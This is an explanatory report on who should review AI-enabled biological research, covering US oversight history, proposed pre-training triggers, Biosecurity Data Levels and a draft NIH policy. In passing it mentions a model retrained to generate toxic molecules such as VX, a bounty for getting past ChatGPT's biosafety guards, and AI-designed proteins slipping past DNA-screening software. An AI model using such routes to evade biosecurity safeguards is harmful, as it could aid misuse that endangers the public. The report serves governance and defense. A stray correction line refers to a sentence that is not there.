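# Who should review AI biosafety: panels inside institutions or central oversight

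## What is being reviewed, and who reviews it now

AI biosafety review is the formal assessment of whether biological work that relies on artificial intelligence could cause harm through accident or misuse. The work ranges from training a model on genetic sequences to growing a virus whose genome a model designed. Universities, companies and governments disagree about who should review it. The reviewer could be a panel formed by the institution doing the work, such as a university's own safety committee, or an outside body, usually part of government, with authority over many institutions. The United States uses both and since the 1970s has debated how much to rely on each.

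AI biosafety review concerns two kinds of AI. General-purpose language models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, can search the scientific literature, plan experiments and help when an experiment fails. Biological AI models, which learn mainly from data such as DNA sequences and protein structures, can predict what a mutation will do, and some can generate new proteins or whole genomes. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) cites a survey that counted 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. Of the 57 leading tools the survey examined closely, 82.5% had at least one open-source component. This matters to reviewers because nobody can recall a model once outsiders have copied it.

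### Biosafety and biosecurity

Biosafety means the practices and controls that prevent accidental exposure to harmful biological material, or its accidental release. Biosecurity means the measures that prevent its theft, misuse or deliberate release. Pricking a finger with a contaminated needle is a biosafety accident, while stealing a vial from the lab is a biosecurity breach. The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) makes much the same distinction, and its definition of biosecurity covers information and technology as well as physical material.

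Debates about AI and biology often treat accidents and misuse as one problem, partly because the same project can lead to both. A laboratory that alters a virus to study how it escapes immunity could leak the virus, and it could also publish instructions that somebody else misuses. Research with a legitimate purpose and a possible harmful application is called dual-use research, and US policy has put its accident risks and its misuse risks before the same reviewers. AI-generated designs complicate the review. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) points out that someone has to make and test such a design before anyone knows whether it works or whether it is dangerous. Until then, a reviewer can't be sure how much containment the design needs or how much a thief would want it.

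Imprecise vocabulary adds to the confusion. The same briefing from the Congressional Research Service, which does research for the US Congress, describes a competition in which OpenAI offers up to $50,000 to people who can get past ChatGPT's "biosafety guards". A laboratory safety officer would call those guards biosecurity measures, because they exist to stop misuse.

The distinction between biosafety and biosecurity still matters. A computer file can't infect anyone, so the concerns about purely computational work are nearly all about biosecurity until a laboratory turns the file into something physical. The committees that now review biology in the United States developed mostly to address biosafety, the risk of accidents with living material.

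### Building, designing and making

An institution might ask a reviewer to approve building a biological AI model, using a model to design something, or making that design in a laboratory. The history of one such model, Evo 2, includes all three stages.

Evo 2 is a DNA model trained on about nine trillion base pairs, the individual letters of the genetic code, from every domain of life. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses known to infect humans. Other researchers later trained it further on 110 such viruses, which, Chan and colleagues report, gave it a modest ability to identify variants of the COVID-19 virus that evade immunity. Anyone reviewing a model's development therefore has to consider both the data its developers use and the data others might add after its release.

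At the design stage, researchers used Evo 2 and its predecessor to generate the text of complete genomes modeled on ΦX174, a small virus that infects bacteria. How much a design exercise should worry a reviewer depends heavily on its aim, and the best-known warning comes from chemistry. Kuiken (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Biological Sciences*, describes how researchers retrained a drug-development model to seek toxicity instead of avoiding it. In under six hours, and without a laboratory, it generated 40,000 molecules that met the researchers' threshold, including the nerve agent VX.

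Making the design means ordering or assembling the DNA and testing it in living cells. When researchers did this with the genomes from the Evo models, 16 of the viruses were viable. Chan and colleagues call DNA synthesis the bottleneck between digital and physical work, and they note that no published study has yet taken a new human pathogen from AI design to laboratory validation. The US government checks purchases at this step. Under a White House policy of November 5, 2026, anyone who receives federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers, who verify both the customer and the sequence. The policy doesn't amount to a review of the research, and its duties fall on suppliers and their customers, not necessarily on the developers of design tools.

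Automation is making design and production harder to separate. Chan and colleagues describe a set of experiments in which scripts written by an OpenAI model directed a laboratory robot that assembled DNA with the intended sequences. Other systems propose a protein, build it, test it and use the result to improve the next proposal. When a committee approves such a system at the outset, it is also approving designs that nobody has seen yet.

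### Internal panels and central bodies

An internal panel is made up largely of people with relevant expertise from the institution doing the research. A scientist submits a description of a project, and the panel decides whether the work can go ahead and under what precautions. American rules commonly refer to two kinds of panel. The institutional biosafety committee (IBC) reviews work with engineered genetic material at institutions that receive money for such work from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research. The institutional review entity (IRE) assesses high-risk life sciences research under separate federal policies. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024) found that local review programs vary widely with each institution's expertise, resources and culture, and many institutions give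 their IBCs duties well beyond what NIH requires.

A central body sits outside the institutions it oversees and may write rules for local panels, license or inspect laboratories, or rule on individual projects. The clearest American case is the Federal Select Agent Program, which two federal departments run jointly under statute. Anyone who holds one of its listed agents or toxins (68 in August 2024) must register, and violators face civil fines. In 2022 the register listed 234 organizations and 8,516 people. According to the Congressional Research Service, no other US biosafety or biosecurity oversight carried enforceable legal penalties as of 2024. Some members of Congress want to go further with the proposed Risky Research Review Act, which would create a federal board with binding power over whether agencies may fund high-risk projects.

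Local panels and central oversight can coexist. In the United States, local panels have normally applied central rules for half a century, and the policy the country adopted in July 2026 puts a single government panel above them. The disagreement is now mostly about who should make the final decision, and for which work.

### How US review came to rest on local committees

In 1973 scientists at a research meeting in New Hampshire discussed a new technique for joining DNA from different organisms. They feared that a harmless microbe might accidentally pick up a gene that made it highly infectious. They wrote to the National Academy of Sciences, whose expert panel asked scientists to postpone certain experiments and called for an international conference and an NIH committee to write guidelines. Johnson's *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (1982) describes how about 150 scientists met at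 Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and recommended matching the containment of each experiment to its perceived risk, which was then hypothetical. NIH's new advisory committee turned the recommendations into the NIH Guidelines, issued in June 1976.

The Guidelines were a condition of funding, not a law. At first they applied only to research that NIH supported. Other federal agencies then required the researchers they funded to follow them, and most companies complied voluntarily. In 1977 and 1978, Congress considered stronger measures, ranging from a moratorium on the research to federal licensing of scientists and laboratories. Two of these bills cleared their full committees, but none reached a floor vote in either chamber. A 1980 bill that would only have required people not bound by the Guidelines to notify the government of their work also failed.

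Meanwhile NIH was loosening its own rules. In January 1980 it relaxed the requirements for some experiments with a weakened laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli*, which researchers used in roughly 80% of all such studies. Many of these scientists now had only to notify their local IBC, instead of sending NIH the details of their experiments. The following year, after representatives of the IBCs wrote to NIH, its advisory committee voted to exempt research with that strain altogether. The biologists David Baltimore and Allan Campbell proposed turning the whole system into a voluntary code with no penalties, but in February 1982 the committee voted 17 to 3 for an alternative that kept the Guidelines mandatory for institutions with NIH funding and kept prior review, by NIH or by an IBC, for certain experiments.

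According to Johnson, after a decade of experience many people had come to believe that the early estimates of risk were exaggerated. Local committees gained responsibility largely because the work seemed safer. That is a good reason to delegate routine work to them, but it doesn't show that they are good at judging hazards nobody has encountered before. Both sides of the current debate tend to cite this history without mentioning that limitation.

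Review came to cover misuse later. In 2011, two NIH-funded projects on H5N1 bird flu set off a public dispute about "gain-of-function" research, experiments that give an organism a new or enhanced ability. A 2012 federal policy covered government oversight of dual-use research, and a companion policy in 2014 covered the duties of institutions. Guidance issued in 2017 covered how federal departments should review work on potential pandemic pathogens.

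The 2024 policy merged all three. It required the institution and the funding agency to review a broad category of research. A more dangerous category, covering pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential, also needed review at the level of the federal department. The 2014 policy had listed 15 agents and toxins, while the new one covered everything on the select agent list and more. The scientist leading a project still made the initial judgment about whether it might fall under the policy.

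Institutions had a year to prepare for the 2024 policy, which was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. On May 5 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), which gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the policy and to "strengthen top-down independent oversight". Two days later NIH withdrew its instructions for implementing the 2024 policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). Universities that had spent the year building procedures had to wait for a replacement, which arrived more than ten months after the 120-day deadline.

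### Where computational work falls

Each of these routes into review starts from a physical organism, toxin or piece of genetic material. The NIH Guidelines apply to people who create or handle engineered nucleic acids. The select agent rules apply to people who possess, use or transfer what is on the list. Under the 2024 policy, a project fell into the broader category only if it met three tests together:

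- it involved one of the specified agents or toxins;
- scientists could reasonably expect one of nine experimental outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible or harder to detect;
- the institution or the funder judged that someone could misapply the results to cause serious harm with little or no modification.

A team that trains a model on viral sequences doesn't handle an agent, so its project fails the first test even if it meets the third. The drafters plainly knew that computation was part of biology, since the policy's definition of life sciences includes bioinformatics. Its definition of dual-use research of concern also covers information as well as materials. A design model could closely fit that definition and still not be covered by the mandatory rules.

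The 2024 policy addressed such cases in a paragraph of voluntary guidance on in silico (wholly computer-based) research. It encouraged institutions to oversee work that could produce models directly enabling the design of an enhanced pandemic pathogen or a novel agent or toxin, regardless of who funded it. The institution would weigh benefits against risks, decide whether the work should proceed, and where appropriate plan how to share the results and datasets responsibly. Institutions that ignored the guidance faced no consequences. Its replacement, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), keeps a similar boundary. It applies when a proposal would turn a computer-made design into a dangerous agent, but it doesn't prohibit purely computational work unless a country, institution or person that the government lists as a concern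 is involved.

One can argue that this gap is only a matter of timing, because a design does nothing until somebody makes it, and at that point the ordinary rules apply.

[Correction: delete the sentence beginning "I think" just above. It is a drafting slip, and the paragraph continues here.]

A model or a design can pass from one institution to another, and the institution that builds the design may be outside the federal rules. A committee that reviews the laboratory work may never learn that a model shaped the design unless the application form includes a question about it.

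### Whether committees learn that AI was involved

Masisi, Amougou and colleagues (2026) studied this question for Africa in *Governing synthetic biology and artificial intelligence (AI) convergence*. They searched publicly available laws, national policies, regional frameworks and the research literature for recurring features that might affect how governments oversee AI in biology. The national documents fell into three broad groups.

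| Type of document | Countries | Main concern of the documents |
|---|---|---|
| AI strategies and policies | South Africa (a draft, since withdrawn), Nigeria, Kenya, Botswana, Ethiopia, Egypt | Innovation, economic growth, ethical use, data protection |
| Data protection laws | South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya, Egypt, Uganda, Ghana | Personal information, with no separate treatment of genetic sequence data |
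| Biosafety and biological weapons laws | South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya, Ghana, Uganda, Ethiopia, Zambia, Egypt, Botswana | Modified organisms, controlled agents and toxins |

They also discussed Cameroon and examined the frameworks of four continental bodies, including the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention. None of the governance instruments they reviewed explicitly required researchers to disclose AI-assisted biological design, computational optimization of sequences, or the use of machine learning in planning experiments. Nigeria's 2019 biosafety amendment has no such requirement, even though it covers gene editing and synthetic biology by name and is among the most forward-looking laws in the group.

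Masisi and colleagues chose documents for their relevance, so their study does not cover all African law, and they examined texts rather than the conduct of committees. A biosafety committee in Nairobi or Accra may well ask about AI without any rule requiring it to. But the study does establish that the gap isn't peculiar to American policy, since laws written in quite different settings also begin with the physical organism.

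Masisi and colleagues propose that committees add a question to their existing forms about whether AI tools contributed to experimental design, sequence optimization or predictive modeling. Work with harmless organisms would get light review, while work that combines regulated pathogens with advanced design systems would get closer review. This would not require a new regulator, but reviewers would need to be able to interpret the answers, and the study found that biosafety training in the region rarely covers computational biology or AI-assisted design systematically.

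## What a review of a biological AI model examines

Rules that start from an organism are of limited help to a committee deciding what to check in a project that involves a biological AI model. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* (Hanke, Rath and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure for the models themselves. It calls for a risk-benefit review, a structured comparison of a project's expected harms and benefits, before anyone trains the model.

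Hanke and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University propose that developers check each planned model against two triggers. A model that met neither would go ahead without review. For other models, reviewers would assess the risks and benefits, combine the two assessments, and recommend precautions in proportion to the risk. A university panel, a company's ethics board or a government funder could do all of this, so the procedure is compatible with both internal panels and central oversight. Hanke and colleagues would keep it voluntary at first. If trials showed that it was useful and workable, they would make it compulsory for models that could contribute to a pandemic.

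### Why review a model before training it

Most discussion of safeguards for biological AI models concerns the period after training, when developers can test what a model does and restrict its use. Hanke and colleagues suspect that the field took this focus from general-purpose AI, where dangerous abilities can emerge without anyone intending them. But many biological models have a single purpose that their developers know from the start. EVEscape's developers, for example, built it to predict which mutations help a virus evade immunity, so a reviewer could have seen the dual-use potential in the project proposal.

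Waiting also leaves fewer options. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behavior, the developer can't recall them, see how people use them or stop users from training the model further, as some did with Evo 2. Leaving hazardous data out of the training set, one of the cheapest precautions, is possible only before training. Hanke and colleagues add that early review is fairer to developers, who would otherwise face demanding security requirements just before publication.

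The history of reviewing biology papers at publication supports their case. In the National Academies workshop proceedings *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), Michael Imperiale of the University of Michigan describes a committee that the American Society for Microbiology set up to examine worrying papers after the 2011 dispute over H5N1 bird flu. The committee has asked authors for changes but has never rejected a paper on biosafety or biosecurity grounds. Imperiale also sat on the federal advisory board that first recommended withholding details of the H5N1 mutations, but the journals, the scientists and NIH didn't follow that advice. He called the publication stage "way too late in the process."

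A committee that never rejects anything may see few dangerous papers. The H5N1 case is better evidence, because reviewers objected and the details were published anyway. By then, however, a World Health Organization panel had backed full publication for its public health value.

Few developers of biological models take precautions at any stage. Hanke and colleagues report that fewer than 1.5% of more than 1,100 models had any safeguards against misuse. The figure comes from Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, which describes the research group's database of 1,196 models released since September 2024. Epoch's staff searched academic databases, used language models to sort through roughly 34,000 candidate papers, and manually checked every entry that reported a safeguard. They found documented safeguards for 3.2% of the models, but more than half of those were leading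 general-purpose language models. Without them, the share falls to 1.4%, or fewer than 20 models.

Epoch didn't test whether the safeguards worked, so the share of well-protected models may be even smaller. But a developer could have a safeguard that no paper mentions, and many of the models, such as those that design drug molecules, may not need one. A figure covering only hazardous models would be more informative. In RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, the research organization and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience placed 13 of 57 state-of-the-art tools in the "Red" category of high concern and judged that another 15 needed individual assessment. The proportion of hazardous models is probably much lower among ordinary models.

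Developers released the weights of only about 23% of the models in Epoch's data, but they shared the training data for 46% and the training code for 28%. Hanke and colleagues warn that outsiders who have both the data and the code can train a copy of a model whose weights are secret, perhaps with help from AI agents. Withholding the weights therefore protects less than it appears to, and a reviewer has to ask about the data and the code as well.

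### The capability trigger

A model meets the capability trigger if its developers can reasonably expect it to have a capability of concern, meaning an ability that could help cause large-scale harm. Hanke and colleagues draw on *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2025), which describes AI counterparts for each experimental outcome listed in the 2024 US policy. For instance, the policy covered experiments that make a pathogen more transmissible, so the paper's list includes models that can design such a change. Other entries concern models that could help a pathogen evade immunity, resist treatment, infect new species or escape detection. The only example that Pannu and colleagues considered fully realized and scientifically validated as of May 2025 was designing viral variants that evade existing immunity.

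They avoided using a list of named pathogens. They concede that such a list is easy to follow, but biologists increasingly combine parts of different organisms, and a new combination may not be on it. A review based on capabilities would also cover models that existing American rules miss.

Nobody can be certain what a model will do before it exists, but Hanke and colleagues argue that developers should assume they will succeed in building what they intend. They say the 2024 policy already expected scientists to anticipate an experiment's outcome before attempting it.

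### The data trigger and the Biosecurity Data Levels

A model meets the data trigger if its developers plan to train it on sensitive pathogen data, whatever they want the model to do. The main advantage of this trigger is that developers can check what is in a dataset before training starts. At that stage they can only forecast the model's capabilities, and a developer who wants to avoid a review has some reason to give a low forecast.

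Hanke and colleagues define sensitive data using the Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), a classification that *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) sets out in detail. Data at BDL-1 or above would trigger a review. More than 100 researchers had endorsed controls on such data at a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Examples |
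|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Nothing that the higher levels cover | The vast majority of biological data |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including animals and plants) | Viral genome sequences, protein sequences and protein structures |
| BDL-2 | How viruses from families that could cause animal pandemics spread between species, survive in the environment or avoid detection | Sequences annotated with their biological effects; tests of which hosts a virus can infect |
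| BDL-3 | What makes viruses from families likely to infect humans transmissible, virulent, or resistant to immunity and treatment | Annotated sequences and laboratory tests of those properties |
| BDL-4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than known natural strains | Annotated sequences from variants with enhanced properties |

The BDL names resemble those of the biosafety levels that rank laboratory containment, but the scales are unrelated, and BDL-3 data needn't come from a level 3 laboratory. BDL-0 data would stay unrestricted, and controls would tighten with each level above it. Researchers would use the most sensitive data inside a trusted research environment, a closed computing system where they run their own code and can take out only checked results. In Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), Jassi Pannu, who helped write the framework, says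 the concern isn't about off-the-shelf versions of ChatGPT and Claude.

The levels assume that a model's abilities stay close to what its training data contain, and some evidence supports this. ESM3, a model that generates proteins, performed noticeably worse on virus-related tests when its developers left viral proteins out of its training data. Before outsiders trained it further, Evo 2 did poorly at predicting how mutations affect human viruses. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a commentary on a National Academies report, likewise describes biological data as the leading indicator of emerging AI capabilities.

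The evidence for the divisions between the levels is weaker. Bloomfield and colleagues rank annotated data above plain sequences because it is hard to predict from a genome alone how a virus will behave in a living body. But they acknowledge that several models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If large models can learn from BDL-1 data the information that the higher levels are meant to protect, the classification will need revision.

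The data trigger also requires some judgment. Bloomfield and colleagues define each restricted level as data "reasonably anticipated to enable" a model to learn certain things, which is a forecast too. But a group of experts could make that forecast once for a whole type of data, and developers everywhere could then look up the answer. Bloomfield and colleagues want policymakers and scientists to write technical documents that do this. Without such documents, two university panels could place the same dataset at different levels. Central rules would therefore help here even if local panels carried out every review.

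### Assessing risks and benefits

A model that meets either trigger would go to a risk review. Reviewers would consider how many capabilities of concern it is likely to have, how severe and how likely each one is, and how many pathogens each would apply to. More data, better data and a higher BDL would raise the score. So would data that nobody else has, because outsiders couldn't build an equivalent model without it.

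Reviewers would also compare the planned model with publicly available ones. A model that only matches an open one adds little risk, but one that might surpass the state of the art deserves close attention. Finally, reviewers would consider how widely the developers intend to share the model and what safeguards they plan.

Many of these models are difficult for a non-specialist to run, which has helped limit access to them, but that protection may be weakening. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven agents built on language models and found that they could handle initial interactions with such tools. A reviewer probably shouldn't count on a model's difficulty to keep non-specialists from using it.

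Methods for reviewing benefits are less developed, and Hanke and colleagues found none for biological AI models. They suggest adapting a 2025 RAND tool for laboratory research, which covers contributions to treatments, vaccines, diagnostics and disease monitoring. Reviewers would estimate how soon a benefit might arrive and how much it would improve on existing methods. Developers would have to show a clear near-term use in public health, and reviewers would ask whether a less hazardous approach could achieve the same thing. This standard would be hard for basic research to meet, because its uses may not become clear for years.

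The reviewers then combine the scores with their qualitative findings into an overall assessment. If it identifies substantial risks, they recommend precautions meant to shift the balance toward benefit. These include:

- leaving hazardous data out of the training set;
- penalizing the model during training for learning harmful sequences;
- keeping the model on the developer's own servers, where software can screen requests and results;
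- giving access only to users whose identity and purpose the developer has verified;
- withholding the weights, the code or some details of the method.

As a last resort, reviewers could recommend that nobody build the model. They could also approve it with a condition. For example, the developer might agree in advance to restrict access if tests showed that the finished model could predict viable variants of viruses that were not in its training data.

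Restricted access may be hard to maintain. At the National Academies workshop, Jim Brase of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory said of releasing a model, "Once anybody gets access to it, it's out of your control." Jennifer Gibson of Dryad, a research data repository, thought that tiered access could be fairly easy technically, but that deciding who should run it was difficult. Brase's point applies most to models that users can download. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can still cut off a user, although any stolen code or data would remain outside its control.

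### Two projects under review

Suppose one university team wants to predict which changes to an industrial enzyme will help it withstand heat. Another team wants to predict which changes to a virus will help it escape antibodies, and plans to train its model on laboratory measurements from a family of viruses that infects people.

The enzyme project looks harmless and may well go ahead without a review. But the list of capabilities that Pannu and colleagues compiled includes designing for the stability of a pathogen or toxin. Some toxins are proteins, so the reviewer has to judge whether the model would work on them. A model that covers one family of harmless enzymes probably wouldn't. A model that predicts the stability of any protein is harder to judge, because its developers could reasonably expect it to work on proteins they have no interest in.

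The data trigger could require a review that the enzyme team does not expect. Hanke and colleagues would require one if "any data" in the training set fell into BDL-1 or above. The training sources that Epoch found most often were the Protein Data Bank and UniProt, two large public collections, and both contain proteins from viruses that infect humans. Read literally, the rule covers a team that downloads either collection in full to study enzymes. The team would lose little by removing the viral entries. Hanke and colleagues expect their triggers to apply to only a small fraction of models, but that will depend heavily on how experts draw the boundary of BDL-1.

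The virus project clearly meets both triggers. Its purpose is a capability of concern, and measurements of immune evasion in a family of viruses that infects humans belong in BDL-3. They would belong in BDL-4 if the family had pandemic potential and the dataset covered variants that evade immunity better than known natural strains.

Reviewers then face the hard judgments, because the predictions that make the model dangerous also make it useful. A vaccine developer wants to know which variants could escape immunity, and so would someone trying to make such a variant. Restricting the model achieves little if an open model already predicts escape equally well, but the case for restricting access is much stronger if the team's measurements are unpublished and unusually good. Some reasonable reviewers could approve the project on the condition that only verified users get access, while others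 could want the model to stay inside a trusted research environment.

Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant ongoing outbreak, because sharing the data quickly can save lives. The reviewers would then have to decide whether to relax the conditions on the model too.

### Thresholds set in advance

Hanke and colleagues start from a single project and what its developers expect, while *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Lee et al., 2026), a RAND report, starts from the capabilities of AI tools across the field. Its "if-then" framework identifies hazardous capabilities, sets a risk threshold for them and matches them to policy responses chosen beforehand. The report also covers how policymakers can prepare before AI reaches a threshold. Lee and colleagues argue that no existing mechanism ties precautions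 to specific advances in the technology, and that current governance can't respond to new hazards in anything close to real time.

Specialists at a workshop described in RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* strongly favored if-then thresholds and wanted specific, measurable indicators of risk instead of broad hypothetical scenarios. Pannu and colleagues had earlier recommended linking model test results to thresholds and precautions chosen in advance, and making the precautions public before training begins.

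Thresholds and project reviews could work together. A review before training can prevent a dangerous model from existing but relies on a forecast, while a threshold can rely on demonstrated capabilities, although someone may have released a dangerous model by then. The conditional approval that Hanke and colleagues describe is in effect an if-then rule for one project.

Someone also has to notice when a tool crosses a threshold. A university panel sees only the projects its own scientists submit, so this job suits a body that can follow the whole field. RAND is building a platform to track new tools continuously, and only trusted government users will have access to its more detailed assessments. It also plans a calculator that would let developers estimate the risk of their own models, though the result wouldn't certify a model as safe.

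### Where the framework is incomplete

Hanke and colleagues refer to risk scores and a composite score but don't provide a scale, weights or a cutoff. They acknowledge that even experts apply terms such as "reasonably anticipated" differently, and that the uncertainty is greater for a model that doesn't exist yet. To make decisions more consistent, they recommend standard criteria with worked examples, at least two independent reviewers per case, and an anonymized registry of past decisions that would show where reviewers disagree. They leave the numbers to expert working groups, which could start with partly quantitative criteria and test them on existing models.

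That is a reasonable answer for a voluntary trial. It would be less satisfactory if review became compulsory, because a developer whose model failed would want to know what standard it had failed to meet. But a few participants in the National Academies workshop worried that risk metrics could deter important research, such as work on countermeasures. Hanke and colleagues argue that even a provisional process focused on the riskiest models could reduce risk substantially compared with having none.

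Dangerous capabilities are harder to foresee in foundation models, which have broad abilities and no single purpose. Hanke and colleagues concede this and ask developers to assess these models carefully. The data trigger helps because it doesn't depend on a model's purpose, but it might not have applied to Evo 2, which learned from human viruses only when other researchers trained it further. Hanke and colleagues do want reviewers to consider whether users could easily modify a model in this way, but as part of the risk review, which a model reaches only after meeting a trigger. The researchers who added the viral data would have met the data trigger themselves if they worked somewhere that applied it.

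A single review before training can't settle such cases. *Ten quick tips for mitigating dual-use risks when using artificial intelligence* (Hattab, 2026) adapts an institutional procedure that also begins by identifying the hazard and weighing risks against benefits, but repeats the review and the decision as work continues. This suits foundation models better but gives the panel more work.

A model's predictions may also be wrong. Hanke and colleagues cite research in which AI-designed versions of proteins got past the software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders. Such proteins weren't active enough to do the original protein's job when researchers tested them in a laboratory, and the software's makers were able to improve it. The risk turned out to be smaller than it had looked on a computer, at least for those designs. But testing a dangerous design means making it, which creates a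 risk of accidents. Pannu and colleagues therefore point to tests with harmless substitutes, which the US government has asked researchers to develop.

Hanke and colleagues don't want reviewers to wait for laboratory proof. They assume that developers will succeed, which makes the review cautious and means some harmless models will face restrictions. Conditional approval can reduce this problem, since a developer could avoid the strictest precautions if the finished model performed poorly on the relevant tests.

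The framework deals mainly with misuse and much less with accidents. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* argues that this imbalance is common in assessments of AI and biology. AI is likely to increase the amount of biological work and the number of people attempting it, including hobbyists and people in poorly equipped laboratories, so accidents could become more frequent. A model could contribute to that trend even if it has no capabilities of concern. Someone would still need to review the experiments that follow from it, which in the United States is usually the job of a local biosafety committee.

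## The case for review inside research institutions

Supporters of local review point out that the same experiment can be safe in one laboratory and dangerous in another. Much depends on whether the safety cabinet works and whether the student doing the experiment has handled the virus before. Colleagues at the same institution can check these things in person, while a government reviewer usually has to rely on a description written mostly by the scientist seeking approval.

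NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), a draft biosafety policy to replace the NIH Guidelines, keeps local review even for the work that NIH wants to control most closely. NIH would have to approve certain higher-risk projects itself, but the institutional biosafety committee (IBC) would also review them and could add precautions based on its "local knowledge of facilities features and personnel capacities." ABSA International (2026), a professional association for biosafety staff, had made a similar case to NIH five months earlier. It wanted each committee's expertise to match the institution's own research, and it wanted IBCs to have authority and funding comparable to those of the committees that review research on people and animals. Its members run and sit on IBCs, so they have a stake in the outcome, but they also know the committees' work firsthand.

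An institution also stays with a project longer than an outside reviewer who sees only the proposal. It employs the staff, maintains the building and hears about accidents, and in principle it can follow the work from the first idea to the published paper. NIH's rules for IBCs deal mainly with the laboratory stage, so an institution that wants its IBC to consider publication must add that task itself. Two respondents to ABSA International's surveys suggested that papers should at least report the containment the researchers used.

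Institutions can change their own rules quickly. Van Andel Institute's *Dual Use Research of Concern* (2025) took effect on January 13, 2025, nearly four months before the federal dual-use policy was due to start. The Michigan institute applied its policy to purely computational work, which the federal government had only encouraged institutions to oversee. NIH began rewriting its biosafety rules in September 2025 and is unlikely to have new ones in force before spring 2027. The comparison is a little unfair, because NIH has to consult the whole country. A single example also doesn't show how many other institutions followed the government's advice on computational work.

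Local panels have the practical advantage of already existing. An institutional biosafety committee has members, forms and a meeting schedule, while a new national reviewer has to recruit staff and write procedures before it can review its first project. But the committees may not have time for more work. In a survey by ABSA International, several biosafety professionals asked for more staff and resources to do the work they already had.

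### From registration to approval

Suppose a university researcher works with a disabled virus that gene therapists use to carry genes into cells. An AI model has proposed new versions of the virus's outer shell, and the researcher wants to make them and see which cells they enter. The steps below follow NIH's draft, which keeps the basic sequence of the current Guidelines.

The researcher makes the first risk assessment, proposes a level of containment and sends the institutional biosafety committee (IBC) a description of the project, called a registration. Laboratories have four biosafety levels, from BSL-1 for work with little hazard to BSL-4 for the most dangerous agents. A separate scale sorts agents into four risk groups by how much they can harm a healthy adult and whether treatments exist. The two numbers often match, but a procedure that sprays a moderately dangerous virus into the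 air may need a biosafety level higher than the virus's risk group.

The committee then makes its own assessment. It must have at least five members, including at least two who represent the surrounding community and have no other connection with the institution. It considers the original virus, the genetic changes and what the researcher will physically do with the virus, and checks whether the rooms, procedures and training are adequate. For the carrier virus, the committee would probably ask whether a new shell could let the virus enter tissues that the original can't, since the draft lists tissue range among the properties a genetic change might affect.

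If the committee approves the project, it tells the researcher which biosafety level and other conditions apply. Work can't start before then. Under the draft, approval would last up to three years, after which the researcher would have to submit a new registration and go through another full review.

Most projects change before three years are up. Suppose the AI model proposes a shell that targets the lungs, and the researcher now wants mice to inhale the virus. Staff could then be exposed in a new way, so the researcher would need the committee to approve an amendment first. A single committee member could review a small change that doesn't affect the risk.

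This system relies on researchers to recognize which changes matter. The committee must periodically review approved work, and a biological safety officer or another official inspects the laboratory, but neither will see every new design. The problem is greater when a model generates new designs every week. A committee could approve a range of designs in advance and ask to see anything outside it, but its members would need to understand the model well enough to set the range.

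After an accident, the committee checks the response and decides whether the laboratory needs further precautions. The draft would require institutions to notify NIH of more serious incidents within 24 hours or as soon as they learn of them, and to send a full report within 30 days.

This process never requires the committee to decide whether the research is worth doing. The draft's risk assessment concerns the likelihood and severity of an accidental exposure or release. Committee members must be able to recommend biosecurity measures "when appropriate", but the draft doesn't require them to compare a project's benefits with its potential for misuse. An IBC that reviewed AI models as Hanke and colleagues propose would therefore have to make a new kind of judgment, as well as learn about a new technology.

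### What the draft NIH policy would change

The draft would extend NIH's rules from engineered genetic material to biohazards in general, including natural microbes that cause human disease, toxins and prions (misfolded proteins that can spread and damage the brain). A laboratory that grows unmodified tuberculosis bacteria would need its IBC's approval under the NIH policy for the first time, although many institutions already ask their committees to review such work. The rules would no longer cover genetically modified plants.

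The rules would still be a condition of NIH funding. An institution that receives any NIH money would have to apply them to all its biomedical laboratory research with biohazards, whoever pays for it.

NIH would sort the research into three tiers.

| Who must approve the work | Main examples in the draft |
|---|---|
| NIH and the IBC | Emerging, novel or animal-borne agents with no established risk group or recommended containment; first requests to lower containment for agents in risk groups 3 and 4 |
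| The full IBC | Natural agents in risk groups 3 and 4; most genetically modified cells, viruses and animals; the most dangerous toxins; some clinical trials |
| One IBC member or a small group | Natural agents in risk group 2; modified agents in risk group 1; well-characterized cell lines; less dangerous toxins; minor amendments |

The bottom tier would be new, because the current Guidelines don't permit a committee to delegate a review to some of its members (NIH, 2026). Under the proposal, the members given a review could still send the project to the full committee, which would be told about every approval they gave. ABSA International had asked for delegation to be allowed, and would have gone further by letting each institution write its own criteria for it.

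IBCs would also gain some authority over containment. They now need NIH's permission to lower it for any project. Under the draft, they could lower it themselves for agents in risk group 2. For the more dangerous groups, NIH would make the first decision and publish it, and other IBCs could then approve the same reduction. This division of labor seems sensible because NIH would deal with each question once, and local committees would decide whether their own laboratories could safely rely on the answer.

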